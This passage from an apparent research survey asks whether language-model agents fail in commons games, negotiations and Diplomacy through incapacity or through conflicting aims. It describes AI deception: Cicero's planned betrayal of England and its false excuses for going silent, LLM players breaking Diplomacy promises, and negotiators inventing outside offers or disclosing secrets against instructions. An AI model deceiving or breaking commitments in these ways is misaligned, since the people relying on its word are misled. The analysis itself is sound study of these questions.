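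The self-interested users drain the reserve when they are less patient. Under greater scarcity, their gap is 0.582 at a discount factor of 0.90, 0.326 at 0.92 and zero at 0.94. Grok's gap of 0.576 is close to the figure for 0.90, and GPT's lies between those for 0.91 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". They use the phrase to describe the reserve's path, and they concede that limited planning, partial understanding of the refill rule or failure to coordinate could each have produced that path.

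### Were the agents impatient?

The prompt gives a reason to doubt that agents drained the reserve out of selfishness. Agents were told that the reserve gets "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below half, inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, and every run started at exactly half. A patient agent that believed the prompt could have concluded that draining the reserve would make room for more energy. The prompt did include a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity, and agents saw the expected inflow for each day. But they saw no history, so they could not notice that the inflow was falling. Nobody asked them to forecast the reserve, so we do not know what they expected.

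The agents also did not know how long the run would last. An agent that thinks each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last expects about ten rounds, and should weigh the future as if its discount factor were 0.90. A discount factor of 0.94, at which the self-interested users preserve the reserve, corresponds to expecting about 17 rounds. So a perfectly patient agent could have looked impatient because it guessed that the run would be short.

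Agents could produce Grok's results without optimising, by following a simple rule: each agent stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off and asks the reserve for whatever it still lacks. Under the published equations, this rule gives reserve gaps of 0, 0, 0.36 and 0.58 in the four conditions, with a request rate of 1.11 and an empty reserve in round 14 under greater scarcity. These are almost exactly Grok's figures, although the paper does not make the comparison. An agent with a discount factor of zero could follow this rule, but so could a patient agent that never thought about the next day. The rule also leaves the reserve intact in abundance, so the full reserves there are not evidence of planning.

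Grok departed from the rule after the reserve ran out. It bought about 28 kWh from the grid, while the rule would have required about 110, so it presumably started switching things off once the shortage began.

Results from another condition make fixed impatience a less likely explanation. When the researchers made the reserve refill faster and raised demand to match, the three models had gaps of 0.63 to 0.72, while self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of 0.19. For impatience to explain the models' gaps, they would have to be much less patient here than in the main experiment. An agent's preference for early rewards should not depend on how fast a reserve refills, but the difficulty of forecasting might. The benchmarks are approximate, however, and may account for part of the mismatch.

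With more reasoning effort, Gemini's gap under greater scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that its problem was largely poor foresight. GPT's and Grok's gaps did not change reliably. Those two models may have favored immediate rewards, or a correct description of the refill rule might have helped them more than extra reasoning.

### How to separate the causes

Four changes to the experiment would help. Researchers could ask each agent, before it moves, how much the reserve will hold in five rounds if the group keeps drawing 11 kWh a night. They could supply a simulator that calculates future reserve levels for any plan, without recommending one. They could announce that the run will be long. And they could put one agent in charge of all four households, which removes any rivalry. If an agent has only one reason for draining the reserve, the results should look like this:

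| Reason | Forecast | With simulator | With long run announced | In sole charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | right | drains | drains | drains |
| Poor foresight | wrong | preserves | drains | drains |
| Expects a short run | right | drains | preserves | drains |
| Expects others to drain it | right | drains | drains | preserves |

*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) reports an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. They had no rivals to exploit or fear, yet they built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity on average and ran the stock 15 per cent below its best level. The paper attributes this to their misperceiving how the stock responds to fishing.

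No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all four tests on language-model agents depleting a shared resource, but several have run something close to one of them.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game where six players contribute to a common pool. If the pool misses its target after ten rounds, all the players lose their savings with a stated probability. Contributing a fair share pays better than contributing nothing only if that probability is above one half. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of these two strategies pays more. Several models answered correctly at different levels of risk but contributed about the same amount at each level.

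These agents erred by being too generous, and four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Still, the result weakens the forecast test, because an agent that correctly predicts a collapse and drains the reserve anyway may be impatient or may not be using its prediction. A wrong forecast is also inconclusive. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that researchers could read more accurate beliefs from models' internal activations than the models stated.

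The nearest evidence comes from agents working alone. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents answered questions by following chains of linked facts, and some first steps looked good but led nowhere useful. Agents that chose one step at a time took these misleading steps, while agents that evaluated future steps did better. Impatience is an unlikely cause because the task offered no early reward.

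Rehm made foresight more important for interacting agents without giving them any more of it. When the lake stayed abundant, groups that could talk but could not pass laws kept every member from starving in 52.5 per cent of runs. When the lake's capacity declined, so that agents had to save early catches for later, only 5 per cent of runs succeeded. Poor foresight would produce this drop. But the declining lake also had no slack, so a little greed would have done more damage there.

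Telling agents that a game has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round in effect sets the discount factor to 0.25. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini cooperated in about 1 per cent of its moves in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with this setting, compared with more than 80 per cent when the chance of ending was 10 or 25 per cent. OpenAI's model cooperated in all of its few recorded moves at 75 per cent. Gemini's defections at that setting look selfish, but the model had taken future rounds into account.

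Whether a move counts as a mistake also depends on what the agent knows about when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' cooperation with the best play for a game with a known last round, but the models had never been told when the game would end. A later version corrected the comparison.

Researchers can also measure impatience with choices that require little planning and no resource management. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, then checks their competence by telling them which interest rate to use. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not fit any consistent pattern of discounting, so a single discount factor may not describe them.

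Selfishness is easiest to separate from bad planning in the last round of a game, when there is no future to plan for. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three open models against scripted partners and disclosed the partners' rules in the prompt, so the models did not have to guess their moves. In one-off questions about dividing money, the models valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally. In the last round of the games, they took more for themselves than those answers predicted. Neither failing to plan far ahead nor fear of the partner explains that difference. For earlier rounds, Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and planning together from the models' moves, and they acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique way to separate the two.

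## Why do language-model negotiators miss good deals and accept bad ones?

An agent that makes a mistake in a commons game usually looks greedy, but in a negotiation it can also look generous, because it may give away money it was supposed to keep.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's private minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's private maximum was $235,000. These reservation values are the worst prices each should accept. Any price between them, in the zone of possible agreement, leaves both sides better off than no deal. At $228,000, for example, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer gains $7,000. The two gains always add up to $10,000, so bargaining only decides how to split that sum, and neither side gains anything if they fail to agree.

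If the seller needed at least $235,000 and the buyer could pay at most $225,000, no price would work for both, and both should walk away. Neither knows the other's limit, so neither knows at the start whether a deal is possible.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | In the house sale | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Making an offer outside its own limit | The buyer offers $238,000 | Generous |
| Accepting a losing deal | The seller accepts $222,000 | Generous |
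| Making an offer outside the allowed options | The buyer offers $226,000 and a car, when only the price is negotiable | Evasive |
| Adding up several issues wrongly | (Needs more than one issue) | Generous or hostile |
| Refusing a profitable offer for good | The seller turns down $231,000 and leaves | Hostile |
| Agreeing when no deal can benefit both | The seller needs $235,000, the buyer has $225,000, and they settle on $230,000 | Like a fair compromise |

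Observers tend to judge a move by its effect on the other side. The first two errors give the partner money, while a final refusal takes away a gain the partner expected. The agent that refuses also loses, but its partner can't see that without knowing the agent's limit. In the last row each side loses $5,000, but a transcript would show two reasonable negotiators reaching a compromise.

The categories overlap, since a wrong total can lead an agent either to refuse a good offer or to accept a bad one. (An offer that the harness cannot read is a separate problem.)

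A refusal may not be an error. A seller offered $228,000 might sensibly hold out for $232,000 and sometimes lose the sale. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can, in general, guarantee every beneficial deal, so even flawless negotiators will miss some. A seller that knowingly risks the sale for a better price is putting its own aim above the joint one, which is a mild form of conflict without mistake or malice.

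### A wrong total

Suppose a landlord and a tenant must agree on the rent, the length of the lease and how many days a year the tenant may sublet. The points below come from payoff tables in Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*. The alternatives in the last row are invented.

| | Tenant's offer | Landlord's points | Tenant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
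| Rent | $900 | 4 | 6 |
| Lease | 30 months | 8 | 8 |
| Subletting | 4 days | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | 18 |
| Best alternative elsewhere | | 15 | 12 |

The landlord should accept, because 18 points is more than the 15 it could get from another tenant. But it leaves the rent out of its total, gets 8 + 6 = 14, and rejects the offer as worse than its alternative. The landlord loses 3 points, the tenant loses 6, and the rejection looks like greed to the tenant.

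The same kind of error can look like kindness. An offer of $600, 30 months and 6 days of subletting is worth 1 + 8 + 4 = 13 points to the landlord. If the model playing the landlord counts the subletting points twice, it calculates a total of 17 and accepts a deal that is worse than its alternative.

Both sides also overlooked a 36-month lease, which would have given each of them 2 more points because both prefer a longer lease.

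### How the models of 2023 negotiated

Davidson and colleagues tested six models from 2023 in games with one or two issues. Agents earned nothing unless they agreed on every issue. The rules forbade them to accept a total payoff below zero, change their payoffs, invent issues, offer side payments or propose values missing from the payoff tables.

Davidson and colleagues checked the agents' offers against their private notes, but did not publish a violation rate for each rule. Before each message, an agent wrote in its notes what it would accept on each issue. If it then offered terms worse for itself than those, it had broken a limit it had just set. The researchers counted an agreement when both agents' notes listed the same terms, and also kept a stricter count that required both agents to say "We agree on all issues."

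| Model, playing itself | Kept to its own notes | Notes matched | Notes matched and both declared agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 79% | 61% | 26% |
| Command Light | 84% | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 46% | 40% |
| Command | 85% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 28% | 19% |
| Chat-bison | 79% | 19% | 10% |

In more than half of the Claude 2 games where the agents' notes matched, at least one agent failed to say the required words. Someone who checked only for those words would have recorded a missed deal, although both agents wanted the same terms.

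GPT-4 followed instructions best but reached few agreements. In early trials its agents would get close, with one at $900 and the other at $1,000, and then keep edging towards the middle with offers such as $925 and $942. The published rent table goes up in hundreds, so these offers weren't allowed. When the researchers showed the agents which round they were in, GPT-4's agreement rate rose by almost 50 per cent. The agents had probably just lacked a reason to stop haggling, since they were already making concessions, although a deadline can also make a stubborn negotiator settle.

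The clearest evidence against hostility comes from games about a single issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, such as a long lease. Two purely selfish agents would have agreed on 36 months. Yet the models' notes matched in only 35 to 75 per cent of these games. When Claude 2's agents agreed, they got 61 per cent of the available points, while GPT-4's got 99 per cent. The agents could not see each other's payoffs and may have mistakenly assumed that their interests were opposed.

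### Concession and rigidity

Shah and colleagues compared people bargaining over the house with four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each of which played itself 100 times. To describe how a negotiator's offers changed, they fitted them to the curve

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *y* is the offer in round *x*, *a* is the pace of concession, *b* is half the total distance conceded, *c* sets the timing and *d* is the centre of the curve. Offers change fastest in a window about 1.32/|*a*| rounds wide. Their concession-rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds. An index near 1 means that the negotiator made its concessions in a short burst and otherwise held still, and an index near 0 means that it conceded steadily.

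| | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The index is a poor measure of who gave in. Negotiations lasted only five or six rounds on average, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any sequence of offers that short. The index also leaves out *b*, the size of the concessions. If a buyer offered $225,000 in every round, *b* would be zero and any value of *a* would fit equally well. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer, which had an index near 0, typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and so took the whole gain. Shah and colleagues nonetheless suggest that this buyer was over-compliant.

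People agreed on prices that split the gain evenly, while sellers played by two of the models typically gained nothing. Sellers played by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini often disclosed their minimum early, against instructions, and a buyer that knows the minimum has little reason to pay more. The same model played both buyer and seller, so the seller's apparent generosity and the buyer's apparent greed don't describe the model's disposition.

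GPT-4.1-mini's prices also depended on seemingly minor details of the prompt. Shah and colleagues tested six combinations of time pressure and outside alternatives. When the prompt described the house and nearby sales, the median price ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 across the six combinations. Without that description, it was $225,000 in all of them. A seller's generosity should not depend on whether the prompt includes this information.

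Some of the models' behaviour does not look like a mistake. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini made up an outside alternative in 7 per cent of negotiations, while people did so in 3 per cent.

### Fifteen thousand sales

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested larger models from 2025. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A profitable deal was possible for only 400 of them. Agents submitted formal offers separately from their messages, so the harness did not need to extract offers from the message text. The prompt also included an instruction to check each price against the agent's limit before acting.

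| Model | Good deals missed as buyer | Good deals missed as seller | Losing deals accepted as seller when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 5% | 1.9% |

When a good deal was possible, each model broke its own limit in less than 1 per cent of negotiations, so the models missed good deals much more often than they accepted bad ones.

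Hard bargaining does not explain most of this pattern. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its minimum price and the others at about twice theirs, yet o3 missed the fewest deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the most as a buyer, although it conceded fastest. It also had the shortest negotiations, so it may have seemed accommodating until it suddenly left. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the explanation better. As a seller, it conceded slowest, took 73 per cent of the gain when it made a sale, and lost more sales than any other seller.

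The losing deals were concentrated in a few pairings. GPT-4.1 accepted a losing deal in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3 (23 out of 200). Its average across all five opponents was 2.3 per cent (23 out of 1,000), so it accepted none from the other four. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 19 losing deals with o3 and none with the others. Both models could evidently keep to a limit over hundreds of negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues think o3 pressured them into conceding.

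The scoring may have contributed too. The offer form had a space for side offers, and the prompt encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the score counted only the price. A seller that accepted a low price because the buyer promised something extra would have been marked as making a losing deal, even if it thought the extra was worth the difference.

Bergemann and colleagues also divided the products into five price levels. When a good deal was possible, at most about 2 per cent of deals at each level broke either side's limit, with no trend across levels. Agents that struggled with large numbers would probably make more errors at higher prices, but there were few errors to compare, and this breakdown leaves out the products for which no good deal existed. The weakest buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 20 per cent of good deals at the second-lowest price level and 10 per cent at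 the highest, where the zone of agreement was usually wider and a buyer who bargained poorly could more easily reach a deal.

### Training with checkable rewards

Software can check whether a price respects an agent's limit, so researchers can train a negotiator without asking people to judge its conversations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with a mid-sized Qwen3 model. It played a buyer against an untrained copy of itself, and the harness prevented that copy from selling below cost. If the buyer's budget was *B*, the seller's cost was *C* and they agreed on price *P*, the buyer's reward was

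*R* = (*B* − *P*)/|*B* − *C*|.

A buyer with a $56 budget for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24 earned 0.79 by paying $30. Paying the full $56 earned nothing, as did ending without a deal. An offer above budget ended the negotiation and earned −1.

In a follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model as a seller. It had three possible buyers, at least one of whom could always afford the product, but it could send only seven messages in total. It received a reward of −1 for naming or accepting a price below cost.

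| On products not used in training | Buyer before | Buyer after | Seller before | Seller after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations in which it broke its limit | 10.4% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Good deals completed | 73% | 92% | 36% | 83% |
| Share of available gain, when it made a deal | 24% | 84% | 5% | 70% |

(The seller's available gain is the gap between its cost and the list price.)

The buyer's over-budget offers almost disappeared within the first few training updates. But between roughly the 12th and 20th updates, it began asking for such low prices that sellers walked away, and it completed fewer deals than at any other point in training. It was respecting its budget by then, so it missed these deals because it bargained too hard. It later learned to concede a little, and after that to persuade.

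### Did training supply a missing ability?

The penalty may have reduced violations by teaching the model to compare a price with its limit, to act on a comparison it could already make, or to give less weight to pleasing its partner. A fall in violations therefore does not show that the model had been unable to respect its limit.

The seller's below-cost errors fell from about 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent in the first 12 of 72 training updates, and the speed of this change suggests that the model already had the ability to avoid them. The seller's share of the gain stayed near 5 per cent, so it was still selling close to cost and had not avoided the errors simply by demanding high prices. Comparing two prices should also be easy for a model of this size, but the untrained model sometimes got it wrong. In one published negotiation over the cologne, the buyer's private reasoning described $60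 as "still within my budget ($56)", although the buyer then offered $56 and so stayed within its budget.

The untrained buyer broke its budget more often under pressure. It did so in 10 per cent of negotiations with an ordinary seller, 19 per cent with an insulting one and 37 per cent with one told to refuse almost every offer. Comparing a price with a budget doesn't get harder when the seller is stubborn, which suggests that the buyer was giving in. But a stubborn seller also keeps its price high for longer, so the buyer makes more decisions close to its limit and has more chances to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues could separate these explanations by counting errors per decision near the limit instead of per negotiation.

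Bergemann and colleagues found that training can also make a model start accepting losing deals again. They first trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate another model's negotiations. When no good deal existed, its rate of accepting losing deals as a seller fell from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent or less. They then trained it by trial and error with a reward that treated a losing deal the same as walking away, giving zero for profit in both cases. The rate rose to 4 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 6.5 per cent against o3-mini. Since the model could keep to its limit after the first stage, the second stage more likely made it accept deals too readily than removed its ability to compare prices, although further training can erase skills.

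The rate of missed deals changed even more. Imitation cut the share of good deals that a larger Qwen3 model completed when selling to GPT-4.1 from 97 to 49 per cent, and the second stage raised it to 99. After imitation, the model missed deals because it had learned to hold out for better terms, not because it negotiated incompetently. When it did sell, it won a larger share of the gain.

Letting a model reason before it answers is a better test of ability than training it, because the model and its instructions stay the same. In the experiment with three buyers, Liu and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3 seller broke its limit in 38 per cent of negotiations without reasoning and 4 per cent with it. For Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from 2026, the rate fell from 7.4 to 0.4 per cent. These results favour a capability failure as the explanation, although time to reason might also help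 a model resist a pushy partner.

A more direct test would stop the negotiation just before a violation and ask the agent whether the price is within its limit. A wrong answer would point to a capability failure. If the agent answered correctly but made the losing deal anyway, it would probably be too willing to agree. Neither result would point to hostility, because a losing deal harms the agent's own side. Another option is to have a separate offer generator choose the price, so that the model handles only the conversation.

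## When a model breaks a promise in Diplomacy, did it betray, forget or blunder?

In the negotiation experiments, a deal took effect once both sides accepted it. In Diplomacy, each player has to carry out its own half of a deal, and it can fail to do so on purpose or by accident.

The board divides Europe into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins. Each spring and autumn of the game, the players talk privately and then write one order for each of their armies and fleets. Agreements made in these talks are not binding, and all orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

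All units are equally strong, so one army attacking another usually achieves nothing. A supporting unit adds its strength to the attack and can belong to a different player. Much of the bargaining is therefore about support. A support order must name the unit it helps and the exact move that unit is making.

### The wrong province

Suppose Austria has an army in Vienna and wants to drive a German army out of Bohemia. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Vienna and Bohemia, and promises to help. The order that keeps this promise is "A TYR S A VIE - BOH", which means the army in Tyrolia supports the army in Vienna in its move to Bohemia. Austria then attacks with a strength of two against one and wins.

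Instead, the model playing Italy writes "A TYR S A VIE - TRI", which names Trieste as the destination. The order is legal because Trieste borders both Tyrolia and Vienna, but it supports a move that Austria isn't making, so it has no effect. Austria attacks with a strength of one against one, so its army stays in Vienna.

Austria can read Italy's order after the turn and may guess it was a mistake. But if Italy had a secret deal with Germany, it could write the same order and apologise afterwards. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be lying to cover a broken commitment.

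Italy looks worse if its order names Galicia, which does not border Tyrolia. That order is illegal, and the harness may replace it with a hold. Austria then sees no sign that Italy tried to help, and may retaliate.

### What a kept promise needs

Italy's promise depends on five links, and each leaves different evidence when it breaks.

| Link | How it breaks | Evidence of the break |
|---|---|---|
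| Sincere intent | Italy never means to help, or decides not to | A private plan, written before the orders, that conflicts with the promise |
| Surviving record | The promise is missing when Italy writes its orders | The text that the model received |
| Correct plan | Italy means to help but chooses the wrong unit or province | Reasoning with the right aim and the wrong move |
| Legal order that matches the plan | Italy plans correctly but writes something else | The model's original answer and the log of rejected orders |
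| Success on the board | An enemy attacks Tyrolia, which cancels the support | The game's report of why the order failed |

The Trieste order could belong in either of two rows. If Italy's reasoning also named Trieste, the plan was wrong, and if the reasoning named Bohemia, the model miswrote its order.

If each of the five links in the chain, including sincerity, independently holds 95 per cent of the time, about 77 per cent of promises are kept (0.95⁵). The other 23 per cent are broken, although only 5 per cent of all promises were insincere.

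Illegal orders often start with a mistaken belief about the board. The benchmark *Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models on a different strategy game, in which fog hides part of the map. It reports that about 58 per cent of their illegal actions came from errors about what was hidden or about the current state of the game. The share may be lower in Diplomacy, where the whole board is visible.

A player may also make a promise sincerely and then change its mind before writing its orders. If it remembers the promise and breaks it for gain, that is conflict. The case is less clear if the ally has attacked in the meantime, because most people would no longer expect the player to keep its word.

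How to interpret a broken promise also depends on the agent's instructions. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents representing nations are told that messages are not binding and that they may act differently from what they said. An agent that breaks its word there still puts its own aim first, but the prompt allows this, so the breach is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a promise elsewhere.

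### Broken promises in the 2025 harness

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presented a harness that lets language models play the full game without special training. In its benchmark, the model under test played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Players had three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games ended by 1925 in game time.

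The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders, depending on the model. When a model's answer was late, unreadable or illegal, the harness prompted it again, and if that failed too, it made the unit hold. To reduce errors, the prompt listed each unit's legal moves and the ways it could support the player's other units. It did not list supports for other players' units, which the model was instructed to work out itself. So models got the least help with the orders they needed to keep a promise to support another player.

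Duffy and colleagues then tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into types. If it found several candidates, it chose the one it was most confident about. Another copy compared that promise with France's orders in the same turn and decided whether France had kept it.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
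|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Defence (non-aggression or protection) | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Offence (a joint attack) | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Support (backing another's move) | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Overall betrayal rates ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues think the models understood the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they kept the promises that were easy to keep and broke the ones that most limited their freedom.

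Clumsiness would produce much the same pattern. France can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and will usually keep it even if the harness replaces one of its orders with a hold, but keeping a promise of support takes one exact order. Combining these rates with how often each model made each type of promise shows that joint attacks and support account for about two-thirds of the broken promises for three of the models and nearly four-fifths for Gemini. Some models were also passive. Before the researchers revised its prompt, Mistral-Small told its units to hold 59 per cent of the time, and a model that leaves most of its units idle will break many promises to act.

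Rejected orders alone probably don't explain failure rates of 60 to 78 per cent, unless most of the rejected orders were supports. That is possible, since Duffy and colleagues say that models rarely used supports and often got them wrong, but they don't give a rejection rate for orders supporting an ally.

Broken promises of neutrality are harder to explain as capability failures. To break one, France usually has to write a legal order that sends a unit where it said it would not go. It may have forgotten the promise, but a formatting error is unlikely to produce such an order. Kimi-K2 and Gemini broke promises of joint attack about equally often, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of neutrality almost three times as often as Gemini did. This suggests that Kimi-K2 was more willing to break its word, though a more active model also has more chances to break a promise of neutrality by accident.

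### What counted as betrayal

Duffy and colleagues do not report excluding promises that France broke by submitting an illegal order. Their instructions to the judge list "failure to act" as a breach, so France would count as a traitor even if it tried to send support and got the order wrong.

They also do not report removing promises overtaken by events. The judge had to consider whether France was under severe pressure and label each breach as pressured, opportunistic, strategic or chaotic. "Chaotic" meant the breach had no strategic or verbal backing, so it is the label closest to a blunder. But the paper gives no rates by label, so readers cannot exclude the pressured and chaotic cases.

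Some of the broken promises may not have been promises. The judge's instructions count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, so a proposal that the other player turned down could count as a promise. The judge could also count a promise about next year as broken, because it compared promises only with the current turn's orders. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three randomness settings, and the answers agreed 84 per cent of the time. This measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

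The published rates are therefore best read as measures of unreliability. An ally deciding whether to depend on Kimi-K2 would want to know that about half its promises fail, whatever the reason. But the rates don't show how many of those failures were betrayals.

The harness does collect better evidence of intent. After the talks, each model writes a private note that includes the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". A note that says "I will not support Austria", followed by no support, would be strong evidence of betrayal. The note is also a point at which the record can fail. Its instructions warn that the model will not see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so a promise missing from the note may be lost. (The template for the order prompt does have a space for the round's messages, so it is unclear how often this happened.)

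Duffy and colleagues describe one case in detail, though they do not compare these notes with the broken promises across their games. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered Italy to pull back two armies and offered in return to move an army of its own and "discuss a DMZ in the Alps". Italy complied. In spring 1908 France invaded, writing in its diary that moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's position. The diary shows that France meant to attack, so the order was not mistyped. But the published extract does not mention the agreement, which was vague and by then three turns old, so France may have disregarded it or forgotten it.

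### Replaying a single turn

The harness can also restore one moment of a game and rerun it 30 to 120 times, a method Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis. It uses about an eightieth of the text needed for the same number of full games. They used it to compare ways a Turkey without allies could gain its enemies' support, and to find out which prompts reduce errors.

With Devstral-Small playing every country, three changes to the prompt increased the share of orders that succeeded. One added a short list of possible moves. Another explained support orders with 12 examples, although this mostly improved ordinary moves and did little for support orders. The third removed the record of past orders, because it tended to sway the models. A model can break a promise unintentionally by copying its order from the previous turn.

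These results show that the prompt's wording affects whether a model can carry out a plan. Duffy and colleagues do not report using the method on broken promises, where it could help to distinguish betrayal from forgetting and blunders.

### The dispute over Cicero

Researchers had already disagreed about broken promises by Cicero, an older system from Meta. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents. The paper describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to.

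In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero could not have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

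Park and colleagues define deception as a regular pattern of producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than truth, whether or not the system itself has beliefs or goals. The North Sea messages may well meet that definition if they are part of such a pattern. But Park and colleagues also say that Cicero never intended to keep its promise, and transcripts alone are weaker evidence for that claim.

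Bakhtin and colleagues' account of how Cicero works suggests another explanation. One module planned moves, and a separate language model wrote messages to match the plan. Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message, and it carried out the latest plan at the end of the turn. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it but conflict with a new plan a few minutes later. Mike Lewis, a researcher at Meta, gave much the same account in a post quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. He wrote that the system was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but "sometimes it changes its mind".

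The planner did give some weight to earlier conversation. It chose the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is how well Cicero expected to do with that action, *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player would choose it after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose a promise makes keeping it 100 times as likely as breaking it. Keeping it then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014 on the planner's scale of value, and Cicero will break the promise if it expects to gain more than that.

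Promises about later turns were less closely tied to Cicero's planning, because the message writer based them on moves predicted by a model that imitated human players, not on moves the planner had chosen. Messages could also contradict the current plan, and Cicero's filter for such messages caught only 65 per cent of them in a test.

The promise to defend England depended on what someone else might do, so it may not have corresponded to anything in the planner. To settle this, researchers would need to see the plan that Cicero's message writer had when it wrote to England. If that plan already included the attack, Park and colleagues' reading would be much stronger.

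Another of their examples fits the two-module account better. After a ten-minute breakdown, Cicero falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's planner only plans moves in the game, and the language model was probably imitating what people say after an absence.

A broken promise is still closer to conflict than to a capability failure, even though Cicero has two modules. The planner took the conversation into account and chose the action that served Cicero better. But it is hard to say that Cicero broke the promise "knowingly" when one module wrote it and another dropped it.

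In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes what it did when it planned to attack an ally. Its honest draft messages would have given the plan away, so a filter blocked them and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologised, saying that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it had picked up this excuse from human players. The excuse worked surprisingly well, and allies often forgave the attack as an honest mistake. An observer who believed the excuse would have mistaken a choice for a capability failure.

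Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken, regardless of intent, whenever a player says it will make a move and that move is missing from its final orders. They acknowledge that this includes honest mistakes and changes of plan, but argue that the listener is misled either way and may act on the false information.

In 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. Their software found broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another and 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero. Yet people suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. The software was rough, since experts agreed with it on only 20 of the 39 messages it flagged in a test. These rates also count all messages,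 including small talk, so they can't be compared with Duffy and colleagues' rates per promise.

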